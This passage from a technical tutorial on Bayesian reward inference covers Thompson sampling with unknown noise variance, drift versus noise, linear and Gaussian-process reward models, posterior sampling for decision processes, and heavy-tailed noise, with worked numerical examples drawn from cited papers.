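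The guarantee for the uniform priors also concerns very long runs. Its error term grows like (ln T)^(4/5), which is still 59% of ln T at a million rounds, ignoring constants.

The advice to "use a uniform prior" is also incomplete, because its effect depends on which parameter the prior is uniform in. In *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023) point out that a prior uniform in the mean and in 1/σ is the same as the Jeffreys prior, and fails in the same way. They also show that the problem isn't limited to Gaussian noise. If rewards are uniformly distributed between two unknown endpoints, a uniform prior on the mean and the width reaches the corresponding bound, but the reference and Jeffreys priors do not.

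Lee and colleagues simulated this second model with six arms, whose means ranged from 3 to 5.5, and averaged 10,000 runs for each prior. The uniform prior had the lowest regret of the three. Over the simulation, the reference prior did about as well as an upper-confidence-bound algorithm known to be optimal in the long run, although the reference prior's regret appeared to grow faster. That fits the theory, in which the reference prior is exactly at the threshold.

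### Putting a floor under the estimated noise

Values of S near zero cause the problem, so the agent can set a minimum for S. For Gaussian rewards, Lee and colleagues replace S with 1 whenever it is smaller than 1, then draw from the usual Student-t. This change lets the Jeffreys and reference priors reach the bound too. In the example above, the agent with the Jeffreys prior would pull the arm again after about 490 rounds instead of 3.4 million.

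The distribution the agent draws from is then no longer a true posterior, and the effect of the floor of 1 depends on the units of reward. The returns of the risky assets mentioned earlier have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so each pull adds about 0.0001 to S. S therefore stays below the floor for roughly the first 10,000 pulls, during which the agent greatly overestimates the noise. Accordingly, the regret bound that Lee and colleagues prove allows about 1/σ² additional pulls of each worse arm, which is 10,000 here. A designer would have to rescale the rewards first, which requires already having a rough idea of how noisy they are.

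An informative prior also sets a floor, because b can't fall below b₀ in the normal-inverse-gamma update, however close together the samples are. With the prior from the start of this section (a₀ = 2, b₀ = 2.5), the probability that the arm's mean exceeds 3 is about 0.005 after the five near-identical rewards, and the agent tries the arm again after about 190 rounds. This prior also requires a guess about the size of the noise, but the designer can express how uncertain that guess is, and the samples gradually correct it.

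### When each arm needs its own noise scale

Saha and Kveton motivate a separate noise variance for each arm with the example of a recommender system that learns which films to promote. Classics get consistently high ratings and low-budget productions consistently low ones, but ratings vary widely for films made for a particular audience. The system therefore needs many ratings to estimate a niche film's average score, but only a few for a classic.

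VarTS keeps a normal-inverse-gamma belief for each arm. In each round, it draws a noise variance for every arm, then a mean from the Gaussian conditional on that variance, and pulls the arm with the highest sampled mean. This is equivalent to drawing each mean directly from its Student-t distribution.

Saha and Kveton bound the expected regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound after n rounds is proportional to

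√n × √(sum over arms of b₀/(a₀ − 1))

where b₀/(a₀ − 1) is the noise variance the agent expects for an arm. The bound has the same structure as the one for known variances. If the prior on each variance becomes very narrow, the two agree up to a constant factor.

Using a separate noise scale for each arm helps when the variances differ. Suppose nine arms have a noise variance of 0.25 and one has a variance of 9, so the variances sum to 11.25. If an agent applied the largest variance to every arm, the sum would be 90, and its square root would be 2.8 times as large. If all ten variances are equal, the agent gains nothing from separate scales.

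Estimating a separate noise variance for each arm may even work worse than estimating one shared variance. Suppose the agent has pulled each of ten arms three times and uses the reference prior. With separate variances, its belief about each mean has 2 degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval extends 4.3 scale units to either side. With a shared variance, all 30 rewards contribute to the variance estimate, so the belief has 20 degrees of freedom and the interval extends only 2.1 units. Sharing also protects against false certainty when one arm's three rewards happen to be nearly identical, because the other 27 rewards also inform the estimate. A shared variance is the better choice when the noise comes from a common source, such as one measuring instrument.

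#### What the experiments compare

Saha and Kveton tested VarTS over 2,000 rounds and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. With ten arms and rewards of 0 or 1, it did about as well as the version of Thompson sampling designed for such rewards. It did better when rewards fell between 0 and 1 with about a tenth of the variance, because it could learn that the noise was small. With Gaussian rewards, a heuristic called UCB1-Tuned had the lowest regret, VarTS came close, and every other method had at least 50% more. VarTS's advantage grew with the number of arms. At 32 arms, its regret was at most a third of any competitor's for binary rewards, a fifth for the low-variance rewards and half for Gaussian ones.

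Learning the noise scales explains only part of this. In the Gaussian test, VarTS received the exact prior that generated the problems, and in the other tests it received a prior estimated from sampled problems. These priors contained information about which arms were likely to be good. The competing Thompson sampling methods had fixed, uninformative priors, and the ordinary Gaussian version also assumed a noise variance of 1.

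Several of the competing methods also adapt to the noise, but without an informative prior. For binary rewards, UCB1-Tuned and two other forms of Thompson sampling, one of them Honda and Takemura's, had the lowest regret after VarTS and the version of Thompson sampling designed for such rewards. A fourth adaptive method, UCB-V, was among the worst because it is too cautious. For the low-variance rewards, the two Thompson sampling methods overtook UCB1-Tuned, and Saha and Kveton suggest that this is because the two methods learn the variances in a more principled way. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of learning the variance, since the methods also differ in other ways. But VarTS had less regret than all four in both tests, so part of its lead probably comes from its prior.

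### Noise that changes from round to round

The noise may also depend on the situation rather than the arm. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of the situation, called the context, before it acts, and the mean reward depends on both the context and the action. Li and Gu (2025), in *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, study the case where each round t has its own noise level σₜ².

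Their method, FGTS-VA, divides each squared error by that round's noise level, so that precise rewards count for more. This extends the precision weighting of the known-variance update to general reward functions. Li and Gu define σₜ² so that the actual variance is at most a quarter of it. Their weighting therefore corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood with at least twice the true variance, which is safer than underestimating it. The method also keeps σₜ above a small minimum, because a noise level of zero would give a single reward infinite weight.

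FGTS-VA then adds a "feel-good" term, which raises the probability of reward functions that predict a high reward in the current context. Ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little in the worst case, and the added optimism corrects this. With this term, the sampling distribution is no longer strictly a posterior.

For mean rewards that are linear in d features, the regret bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

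d√Λ + d, where Λ = σ₁² + … + σ_T²

An earlier feel-good method that ignores the noise levels has a bound of d√T. If σₜ² is 0.01 in 90% of the rounds and 1 in the rest, Λ is about 0.11T, and the main term is about a third of d√T. With exact rewards, the bound is d, apart from logarithms, however long the agent runs.

In return, the agent must know σₜ² at the start of each round, before it chooses an action. Its choice therefore can't affect the noise level, which rules out the film example. VarTS covers the opposite case, where noise differs between arms but stays constant over time, and needs only a prior.

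In most applications the noise levels are unknown, though a sensor that reports its own accuracy could supply them. If they follow no pattern, the agent can't work them out either, because it receives only one reward per round and can't use that to distinguish an unusual mean from an unusual amount of noise. Li and Gu's comparison of linear methods includes an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, SAVE, that achieves the same rate without being told the variances, so a good bound on total regret doesn't require knowing them. LinVDTS, the only Thompson sampling method in the comparison that doesn't need the variances, has a bound that is worse by a factor of √d.

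### Noise or drift

So far each mean reward has stayed the same over time. If it can change, a surprising reward may be due to noise or to a change in the mean. The agent should mostly ignore a surprise due to noise, because it is little help in predicting the next reward, but should update its estimate if the mean has changed.

The simplest model lets the mean take a random step before each new reward. The step is Gaussian with mean zero and variance q, the drift variance, and the noise variance is σ² as before. Suppose the agent's belief after the last reward was N(m, v). The drift widens it to N(m, v + q). When a reward r arrives, the agent updates as follows:

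gain = (v + q) / (v + q + σ²)

new mean = m + gain × (r − m)

new variance = (1 − gain) × (v + q)

This procedure is the Kalman filter, and the gain is the fraction of each surprise that the agent adds to its estimate. With q = 0 it is the known-variance update in a different form, and the gain shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate. With any drift at all, the gain settles at a positive value that depends only on the ratio of the two variances:

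gain² / (1 − gain) = q/σ²

The gain settles near 0.10 if the drift variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, near 0.27 if it is a tenth, and near 0.62 if the two are equal.

More noise lowers the gain and more drift raises it, but both make the rewards more variable. The agent can tell them apart only from the order of the rewards. Drift persists, but noise affects only one reward, so an upward jump tends to be followed by a fall. In this model the change from one reward to the next has variance q + 2σ², and two successive changes have covariance −σ². The agent can therefore estimate σ² from the covariance, then subtract 2σ² from the variance to estimate q.

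The five samples can illustrate this with two hypotheses, one of pure noise (σ² = 2.5, q = 0) and one of mostly drift (σ² = 0.5, q = 1). Both start from the prior N(0, 4) for the mean, and the agent considers them equally likely.

| Order of the rewards | Probability of drift | Estimate of the current mean under noise | Estimate under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 3.64 |
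| 2, 0, 4, 1, 3 | 0.08 | 1.78 | 2.61 |

The steady rise makes drift almost nine times as likely as noise, and the shuffled order makes noise twelve times as likely as drift. Both rows contain the same numbers, so a model with a fixed mean could not have distinguished one from the other.

An agent that infers only one of the two variances will attribute all unexplained variation in the rewards to that one. Suppose the mean is constant and the noise variance is 2.5, but the agent assumes a noise variance of 0.25 and estimates the drift variance q from the changes between successive rewards. Those changes have a variance of 5, so it estimates q as 4.5. Its gain settles at 0.95 instead of approaching zero, so its estimate of the mean closely follows the latest reward, with an error variance of about 2.3 however many samples arrive. An agent that instead assumes there is no drift treats real changes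 in the mean as noise, and its gain keeps falling until it hardly responds to them.

Inferring both variances together avoids these errors, but the posterior no longer has a simple formula. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A Model for Learning Based on the Joint Estimation of Stochasticity and Volatility*, approximate it by simulating many candidate pairs of variances and running a Kalman filter for each. They call the noise "stochasticity" and the drift "volatility". When they prevent the model from inferring the noise, it attributes noise to drift and learns faster in noisier conditions, where it should learn more slowly. They suggest that a similar confusion might explain some findings about learning in people with anxiety.

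Healthy learners seem able to distinguish drift from noise, at least roughly. In *Computational Processes of Simultaneous Learning of Stochasticity and Volatility in Humans* (2024), Piray and Daw report two large prediction experiments that varied both. Participants saw only the outcomes, yet their learning rates rose with the drift and fell with the noise.

In a bandit, drift also changes what the agent believes about arms it isn't pulling, because each round adds the drift variance q to their variance. Without drift, if the competing arm has a mean of 3, the probability that Thompson sampling pulls the arm with posterior N(1.78, 0.44) stays at 0.033 per round until that arm is pulled. With q = 0.25 and a competing arm that doesn't drift, the probability reaches 0.30 after 20 rounds without a pull. Drift therefore prevents an unlucky start from ruling out an arm for long, but the agent keeps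 losing reward to exploration for as long as it runs.

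## Reward parameters shared across states, and planning with them

In the problems so far, each arm had its own mean reward, and pulling one arm taught the agent nothing about the others. Learning each reward separately is too slow in a decision process with thousands of states, because the agent would have to visit every state, probably several times. If states resemble each other, the agent can describe them by a few features and learn how much each feature contributes to the reward.

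### Rewards as a weighted sum of features

Let φ(s,a) be a list of d numbers, the features, that describe action a in state s. The linear model assumes

r̄(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ = φ₁θ₁ + φ₂θ₂ + …

The agent knows the features and has to infer the weights θ. Its prior is N(m₀, V₀), where m₀ lists the expected weights and the matrix V₀ has their variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The noise is Gaussian with a known scale σ. After n samples, the logarithm of the posterior is

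−½ (θ − m₀)ᵀ V₀⁻¹ (θ − m₀) − Σ (rᵢ − φᵢ·θ)² / (2σ²) + constant

As with one arm, this is quadratic in the unknown, so the posterior is a Gaussian, N(m, V). Matching the coefficients gives

V⁻¹ = V₀⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

m = V (V₀⁻¹m₀ + (1/σ²) Σ rᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢφᵢᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of features j and k. These formulas are the one-arm formulas with matrices in place of numbers, and the precisions still add. For any action with features φ, tried or not, the agent's belief about the mean reward has mean φ·m and variance φᵀVφ.

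Suppose a robot picks berries on plots that may have water (the first feature) and shade (the second). The prior on the weights is N(0, I), so they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance is also 1. The robot receives a reward of 2 on a plot with water only, (1,0), and then 2 on a plot with both, (1,1). V⁻¹ then has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so V has the rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). The sum Σ rᵢφᵢ is (4, 2), and the posterior mean weights are (1.2, 0.4).

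| Plot | Belief before any reward | After the first reward | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water only (1,0) | N(0, 1) | N(1, 0.5) | N(1.2, 0.4) |
| Water and shade (1,1) | N(0, 2) | N(1, 1.5) | N(1.6, 0.6) |
| Shade only (0,1) | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(0.4, 0.6) |

The robot has never visited a plot with shade only, but it now predicts a mean reward of 0.4 there, with a variance of 0.6.

The robot expected a second reward of 1 and received 2. The extra 1 could come from the value of water, the value of shade or noise. Their variances at that point were 0.5, 1 and 1, respectively, and the update divides the extra 1 in proportion to them, assigning 0.2 to water, 0.4 to shade and 0.4 to noise.

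The covariance is negative (−0.2) because the second reward is evidence about the sum of the two weights. If water is worth more than 1.2, shade is probably worth less than 0.4. A robot that visited only plots with both features would eventually learn the sum exactly, but not how much each feature contributes to it. With this prior, the variance of each weight would never fall below 0.5, so neither weight is identifiable from such data.

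A separate mean for every state and action is a special case of the linear model, in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. Each φᵢφᵢᵀ then has a single non-zero entry, on the diagonal, so weights that are independent in the prior stay independent in the posterior. Each pair gets the one-arm update from its own samples, and an untried pair keeps its prior.

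Sharing parameters helps only if the features describe the rewards well. Suppose water or shade alone is enough for a good harvest, so the true mean reward is 2 on all three plots. As the robot collects samples from the first two plots, its weights approach (2, 0), and it becomes certain that the plot with only shade yields nothing. Thompson sampling then has almost no chance of trying that plot. A robot with a separate mean for each plot would have stayed uncertain about that plot and tried it.

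### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process needs no list of features, because it puts the prior directly on the mean-reward function. Write x for a state and action together. The designer chooses a prior mean μ(x) and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the prior covariance between the mean rewards at x and x′. The higher the covariance, the more a sample at x reveals about x′. After n samples, the belief about the mean reward at x is Gaussian, with

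mean = μ(x) + **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(**r** − **μ**)

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

K is the matrix of covariances between the sampled points, **k** lists the covariances between x and each of them, and **r** − **μ** lists the rewards minus their prior means. The linear model is the Gaussian process with mean φ·m₀ and kernel φ(x)ᵀV₀φ(x′). For the plot with shade only, the formula gives 0.4 times the second reward minus 0.2 times the first, which equals 0.4, as before.

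A common kernel is exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the lengthscale. Mean rewards are nearly equal at points much closer together than ℓ, and almost independent at points several lengthscales apart.

The noise variance appears only on the diagonal of K + σ²I, because noise affects each sample separately. If σ is zero, the posterior mean passes exactly through every sample. With a larger σ, it can pass between them. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the lengthscale is 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at position 0 and of 2 at position 0.1. An agent that assumes exact rewards interprets the difference as a steep slope and predicts a mean reward of 6.9 at position 1.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.55. An agent that assumes a noise variance of 1 predicts 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Underestimating the noise can therefore distort predictions at positions the agent has never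 visited, whereas with separate arms it distorts only the beliefs about arms the agent has sampled.

### When the agent must also choose the prior

Designers rarely know the right kernel. They usually pick the one that makes the rewards so far most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, point out that this has no guarantee of finding the right kernel when the agent chooses its own data. They study a method, HP-GP-TS, that treats the prior as one more unknown. The agent starts with a list of candidate priors and a probability for each. In each round it takes these steps:

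1. Draw one prior according to the current probabilities.
2. Draw a mean-reward function from that prior's posterior.
3. Pull the arm with the highest value in the drawn function.
4. Multiply each prior's probability by the density it gave to the new reward, and rescale.

The berry plots illustrate the last step. Suppose the robot considers two priors equally likely: the linear one, and one in which the three plots have independent means with the same variances as before (1, 2 and 1). The two rewards of 2 are 1.75 times as probable under the linear prior, because it makes similar rewards on the first two plots more likely. The linear prior's probability therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the predicted reward for the plot with shade only is 0.25, between the linear prior's 0.4 and the independent prior's 0. Maximum likelihood would use only the linear prior, even though two rewards barely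 distinguish the two priors.

In one of Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani's simulations, the true prior had one of six kernels and the agent had 500 rounds to choose among 500 arms. HP-GP-TS had nearly as little regret as an agent that knew the kernel. The maximum-likelihood version had much higher regret, which also varied more between runs, because it sometimes explored too little. Both versions used the true kernel in about 63% of rounds, but many of the wrong kernel choices were harmless because several kernels produce similar posteriors.

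Optimism about the prior didn't work well either. The existing method PE-GP-UCB picks the prior and arm with the highest upper confidence bound and drops a prior when its prediction errors grow too large. It chose the same kernel in over 96% of rounds, because that kernel gives the widest intervals away from the data. The method may never test a prior that predicts low rewards everywhere, because that prior may never have the highest bound. On average, the elimination methods removed at most one of the six kernels and used the true one in about 17% of rounds, no better than guessing.

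Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani also prove that the expected regret of HP-GP-TS grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and they identify errors in earlier proofs for the same algorithm. One term of their bound grows in proportion to the number of candidate priors, but adding candidates did not increase regret in their experiments, so this term probably overstates the regret. The guarantee requires that the true prior is among the candidates and that the agent knows the noise variance. Knowing the noise variance matters because a short lengthscale and a large noise variance can both explain why neighbouring samples differ.

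### Start-up cost and later cost

How much regret does the agent suffer while it learns shared weights? Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, answer this for Thompson sampling with linear mean rewards, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Let L be the greatest length of a feature vector and tr(V₀) the sum of the weights' prior variances. Apart from constants and logarithms, expected regret over T rounds is at most

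σd√T + dL√tr(V₀)

The second term is the initial loss, which depends on the prior but not on T. A very bad action loses about L√tr(V₀), and the agent may have to explore all d directions before it can avoid such actions. The first term is the later loss, which depends on the noise scale and keeps growing with T, but the prior hardly affects it.

The proof uses the fact that, under posterior sampling, the drawn weights and the true weights have the same distribution given the data. So the best action's expected reward under the true weights equals the chosen action's expected reward under the drawn weights. Expected regret in a round is therefore the average difference between the chosen action's reward under the drawn weights and its reward under the true weights. This difference is at most about √d times the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that action's mean reward. The rest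 of the proof adds up these standard deviations over all rounds.

With a single weight, a feature that always equals 1, a prior width of 10 and a noise scale of 1, the standard deviation is 10 before the first sample, about 1 after it, and about 1/√n after n samples. Over 100 rounds, the first round adds 10 to the sum of these standard deviations and the other 99 add about 18. With a prior width of 100, the first round adds 100 and the others still add about 18. A single sample reduces even a very wide belief to roughly the noise scale, so the prior width affects only the first round.

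If each of the d weights has prior standard deviation τ and the samples are spread evenly over them, the sum is about dτ + 2σ√(dT). Multiplying by √d gives d√d τ + 2σd√T. This matches the theorem for L = 1, since tr(V₀) = dτ² in this case.

In 2020, Kalkanli and Özgür proved an earlier bound that multiplied the prior's width by √T. Suppose there are ten weights, with a prior width of 10, a noise scale of 1, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds. Without constants and logarithms, the new bound is 1,000 + 316, and the old one is about 31,600. Making the prior ten times as wide raises the new bound to about 4,200 and the old one to about 316,000. A designer who knows little about the weights can therefore choose a wide prior, which adds a moderate, one-off amount to the new bound.

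Zhu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid the start-up loss if the available actions cover every direction, because each reward gives information about the weights in only one direction. Their lower bound on this loss matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors for priors whose variances aren't extremely uneven.

The result holds on average over problems drawn from the prior and assumes that the prior and noise scale are correct, so it is consistent with the finding that a wrong variance can cause linear regret for a very long time in linear bandits. An extension covers other noise distributions and priors, provided their densities fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

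### Sampling a whole decision process

In a decision process, the agent needs the transition probabilities as well as the mean rewards. It can infer unknown transition probabilities from counts. Suppose an action has led to one state three times and to another once, and the prior counts as one extra observation of each. The expected probabilities are then 4/6 and 2/6. The full belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which also describes the uncertainty in these estimates.

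*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed applying posterior sampling to the whole Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the agent draws mean rewards and transition probabilities together from the posterior, solves the Bellman optimality equation for the drawn process, and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends.

If states share reward weights, the agent should draw the weights once and use them in every state. Suppose the berry robot can choose between a path through two plots with water only and a path through three plots with shade only. The paths are worth 2θ₁ and 3θ₂, which the robot estimates at 2.4 and 1.2. If it draws the weights (0.9, 0.8), the totals are 1.8 and 2.4, and it takes the shaded path. Over many draws it does so 35% of the time. If it drew each plot's mean reward separately, high and low draws along a path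 would partly cancel, and it would take the shaded path only 23% of the time. This is too low because if shade is worth more than the robot estimates, it is worth more on all three plots.

Strens himself used a separate mean reward and noise scale for each state and action. His prior for the noise scale kept it from collapsing to zero after similar rewards. He tested the method on three small problems, including a chain of five states. Moving forward gives no reward until the agent reaches the end, where each further forward move gives 10. The other action gives 2 and returns the agent to the start. Each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. The best policy earns 3,677 per 1,000 steps on average. Posterior sampling earned 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the next. A planner that used average rewards and a hand-designed exploration rule earned 2,855 and 3,450. The simplest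 version of Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't model the process, stayed at around 1,600.

In a maze with 264 states, however, posterior sampling earned half as much as the hand-designed rule in the first phase of 20,000 steps (750 against 1,508), though it was slightly ahead by the eighth phase. Posterior sampling makes an independent draw for each of about a thousand state–action pairs, so almost every sampled maze probably contains some imaginary reward that the agent then pursues. Shared reward weights would reduce this problem, because one visit would rule out imaginary rewards in many similar states.

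#### A regret bound for decision processes

Strens gave no bound on regret. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied one for episodes of fixed length H and rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithms, expected regret over T steps is at most of the order of

H × (number of states) × √(number of actions × T)

As in the linear bandit result, the proof uses the fact that the drawn process and the true one have the same distribution given the data. Expected regret therefore equals the expected difference between the policy's value in the drawn process and its value in the true one. Only errors about the states and actions the policy visits contribute to this difference, so when the agent loses much from these errors, it also collects the samples that correct them.

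The bound's √T growth rate is the best any algorithm can achieve, but the bound is too loose to predict actual losses. Osband and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent can drift downstream for a small reward or swim upstream for a much larger one. They measured a regret of 69 over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20. The bound for that setting is about 17,000 before constant factors, which is more than the 10,000 an agent could possibly lose with rewards between 0 and 1.

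| Problem (10,000 steps) | Regret of posterior sampling | Regret of UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no episodes | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random processes, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random processes, no episodes | 7,300 | 113,000 |

UCRL2 computes a confidence range for each reward and each set of transition probabilities, then acts optimally for the most favourable process within those ranges. Osband and colleagues attribute its higher regret than posterior sampling to this construction, which allows every estimate to be wrong in the agent's favour at once. Posterior sampling had an advantage on the random processes because they were drawn from the prior it used, but it also had much lower regret on RiverSwim, which was not drawn from that prior. However, all of these problems are tiny, and UCRL2's ranges are wide because its designers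 wanted a worst-case guarantee.

### Why the agent keeps one policy for a whole episode

The agent could draw a new process after every step, as Thompson sampling does in a bandit. Strens argues against this because testing a hypothesis often takes a consistent series of actions. Suppose an unknown reward lies ten steps to the right, the posterior makes left and right equally likely to be the best direction, and the agent learns nothing on the way. An agent that draws once per episode walks straight to the reward in half of its episodes. An agent that draws before every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of moving right ten times in a row, and usually wastes steps going back and forth.

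Keeping the policy fixed also saves computation, since the agent solves only one process per episode. But the agent ignores what it learns until the episode ends, so it keeps following the policy even if the first reward shows that the drawn process was badly wrong.

Many problems have no natural episodes, so the designer must decide when the agent draws again. In the maze, Strens's agent drew a new process whenever it returned to the start and also every 24 steps, in case it never returned. In their tests without episodes, Osband and colleagues used a rule from UCRL2, under which the agent draws again when the number of visits to any state–action pair has doubled. Under this rule, the agent changes its policy often at first and less often later.

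### Planning for what future samples will reveal

Posterior sampling explores because its draws vary, without calculating how useful a sample would be. A Bayes-optimal agent accounts for this usefulness when it chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward under its current beliefs, because that expectation includes how later rewards will change its beliefs and actions.

To do this, the agent treats its belief b as part of the state. The Bellman equation becomes

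V(s, b) = maxₐ [ expected reward under b + expected V(s′, b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the next reward and state. An action with a low expected reward may still be the best choice if it leads to a belief that allows better decisions.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 1, and a new arm gives either 3 every time, with probability 0.2, or 0 every time, with probability 0.8. The new arm's expected reward is 0.6, so it is the worse choice for a single round. With ten rounds, trying it first earns 0.6 on average and reveals which arm is better. The other nine rounds then earn an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 each, for an expected total of 13.2, compared with 10 from always choosing the safe arm. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the new arm immediately whenever at least three rounds remain. Thompson sampling tries it with probability 0.2 in each round until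 it has tried it once. It may do so even in the last round, when the information is useless. Its expected total over ten rounds is 11.9.

Noise reduces the value of trying the new arm. If its rewards have Gaussian noise with a scale of 3, the agent can no longer tell for certain from one sample which arm is better. An agent that tries the new arm once and then commits to whichever arm looks better earns about 10.3, only slightly more than if it never tried the new arm.

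How far posterior sampling falls short of the best possible policy depends on the problem. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result by Guha and Munagala for two-armed bandits: on average, Thompson sampling pulls the worse arm at most twice as often as the best possible policy. In the ten-round example without noise, Thompson sampling pulls it 1.43 times on average and the best policy 0.8 times. For decision processes, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2024) that posterior sampling can be very inefficient and far from Bayes-optimal. One reason is that gathering information may take several steps that are not optimal in any sampled process, because the agent plans as if its sample were true and it had nothing left to learn.

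A Bayes-optimal agent may also never find the best policy. If each round counts for less than half as much as the one before, trying the new arm isn't worthwhile, and the agent stays with the safe arm forever. The safe arm is the worse one in a fifth of cases, but no other policy has a higher expected total reward under the agent's beliefs. Posterior sampling would eventually try the new arm, but its total reward would be lower on average.

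#### Why exact solutions are rare

Planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count them for a process with known rewards and unknown transitions. If any state can follow any other, the number of reachable combinations of state and belief is multiplied by the number of states at each step. With ten states, there are 10²⁰ combinations after 20 steps. Unknown rewards make planning even harder, because a noisy reward can take any value on a continuous scale, and each value leads to a different belief.

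Approximate planning methods look only a few steps ahead or simplify the value of information. Forward search examines every belief reachable within a fixed number of steps and uses a rough estimate beyond that. One heuristic adds a bonus to each action's expected value, equal to the average improvement the agent would gain by immediately learning that action's true value. This takes little computation, but it can miss information that becomes useful only after several further steps. Another method adds a bonus proportional to the posterior standard deviation of the mean reward, plus a similar bonus for the transitions. Fellows and colleagues train a neural network whose input includes the agent's whole history. Its policy would be Bayes-optimal if training were complete, and in their search-and-rescue task it came close after a few training steps per observation.

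## Outliers, flipped rewards and biased noise

The likelihoods so far assume noise that averages to zero and has a known shape. Real reward signals can break both assumptions. A sensor may occasionally report an extreme value, an automatic checker may pass wrong answers, or a gauge may read too high every time. Some of these faults only slow the agent's learning, while others leave an error that no number of samples can remove.

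### One wild reward

With the prior N(0, 4) and a noise variance of 2.5, the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave a posterior mean of 1.78. If the last reward is 40 instead of 4, the posterior mean rises to 8.18, more than twice the largest of the other four rewards. The posterior variance stays at 0.44, so the agent is almost certain that the mean exceeds 6.

An agent that also infers the noise variance is less confident. With the normal-inverse-gamma prior used earlier, its expected noise variance rises from 2.46 to about 178, and its posterior variance for the mean rises to about 32. But its posterior mean is still 8.18, because the formula for the posterior mean weights every reward equally.

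This happens because of the Gaussian shape. The slope of the log likelihood measures how strongly a reward pulls the estimate towards itself. For Gaussian noise the slope is (r − r̄)/σ², so the pull keeps growing with distance. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same variance of 2.5, the likelihood is proportional to 1/[2.5 + (r − r̄)²]² and the slope is

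4(r − r̄) / [2.5 + (r − r̄)²]

This pull is strongest at a distance of about 1.6 and then fades, because a very distant reward is easier to explain as noise.

| Fifth reward | Posterior mean, Gaussian noise | Posterior mean, Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 1.53 |
| 40 | 8.18 | 1.40 |
| none | 1.30 | 1.36 |

An agent that applies Bayes' rule with a heavy-tailed likelihood gives less weight to rewards far from the rest, so it doesn't need a separate rule for deciding which rewards are outliers.

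With a symmetric heavy-tailed likelihood, the agent may discount a genuine reward because it is far from the others. For example, an arm that gives a reward of 1,000 once in a hundred rounds and zero otherwise has a mean reward of 10, but the agent would treat the 1,000 as noise and estimate a mean near zero. This likelihood is therefore suitable when outliers come from a faulty sensor but not when they are rare, genuine rewards, and the agent can't distinguish these cases from a few samples.

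### Thompson sampling with stable noise

*Thompson Sampling on Symmetric α-Stable Bandits* (Dubey and Pentland, 2019) covers noise with much heavier tails than in the Student-t example. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The exponent α, which is at most 2, determines how heavy the tails are. The distribution is Gaussian when α = 2, but for smaller α the density falls only like 1/|x|^(1+α) and the variance is infinite. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, so the paper restricts α to values between 1 and 2. The noise scale σ still measures the spread, but it is no longer related to a standard deviation.

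Averaging helps much less with such noise. The average of n rewards has a scale of σ × n^(1/α − 1). To halve this scale, an agent needs four times as many samples with Gaussian noise (α = 2) and about 20 times as many with α = 1.3.

The stable density has no general formula, so the agent can't evaluate the likelihood directly. Dubey and Pentland get around this by giving each reward its own hidden variance multiplier λ. For a given λ the reward is Gaussian with variance λσ², and λ itself comes from a stable distribution on the positive numbers. If the agent knew the multipliers, and its prior for the mean were N(m₀, σ²), it could use the known-variance update with a weight of 1/λ for each reward:

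posterior mean = (m₀ + Σ rᵢ/λᵢ) / (1 + Σ 1/λᵢ)

posterior variance = σ² / (1 + Σ 1/λᵢ)

With rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 and m₀ = 0, the posterior mean is 7.7 if every multiplier is 1. Raising the last multiplier to 400 lowers the posterior mean to 1.2.

The agent doesn't know the multipliers, so it alternates between drawing multipliers given the current mean and drawing a mean given those multipliers. To draw a multiplier, it proposes a value from the prior and accepts it with a probability proportional to the Gaussian density of the reward under that value. If the reward is far from the current mean, the agent nearly always rejects small multipliers. To save time, Dubey and Pentland's algorithm draws a multiplier only for the newest reward and never revises the older ones. As a result, the posterior converges more slowly, and a reward that arrived while the estimate was poor may keep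 the wrong weight.

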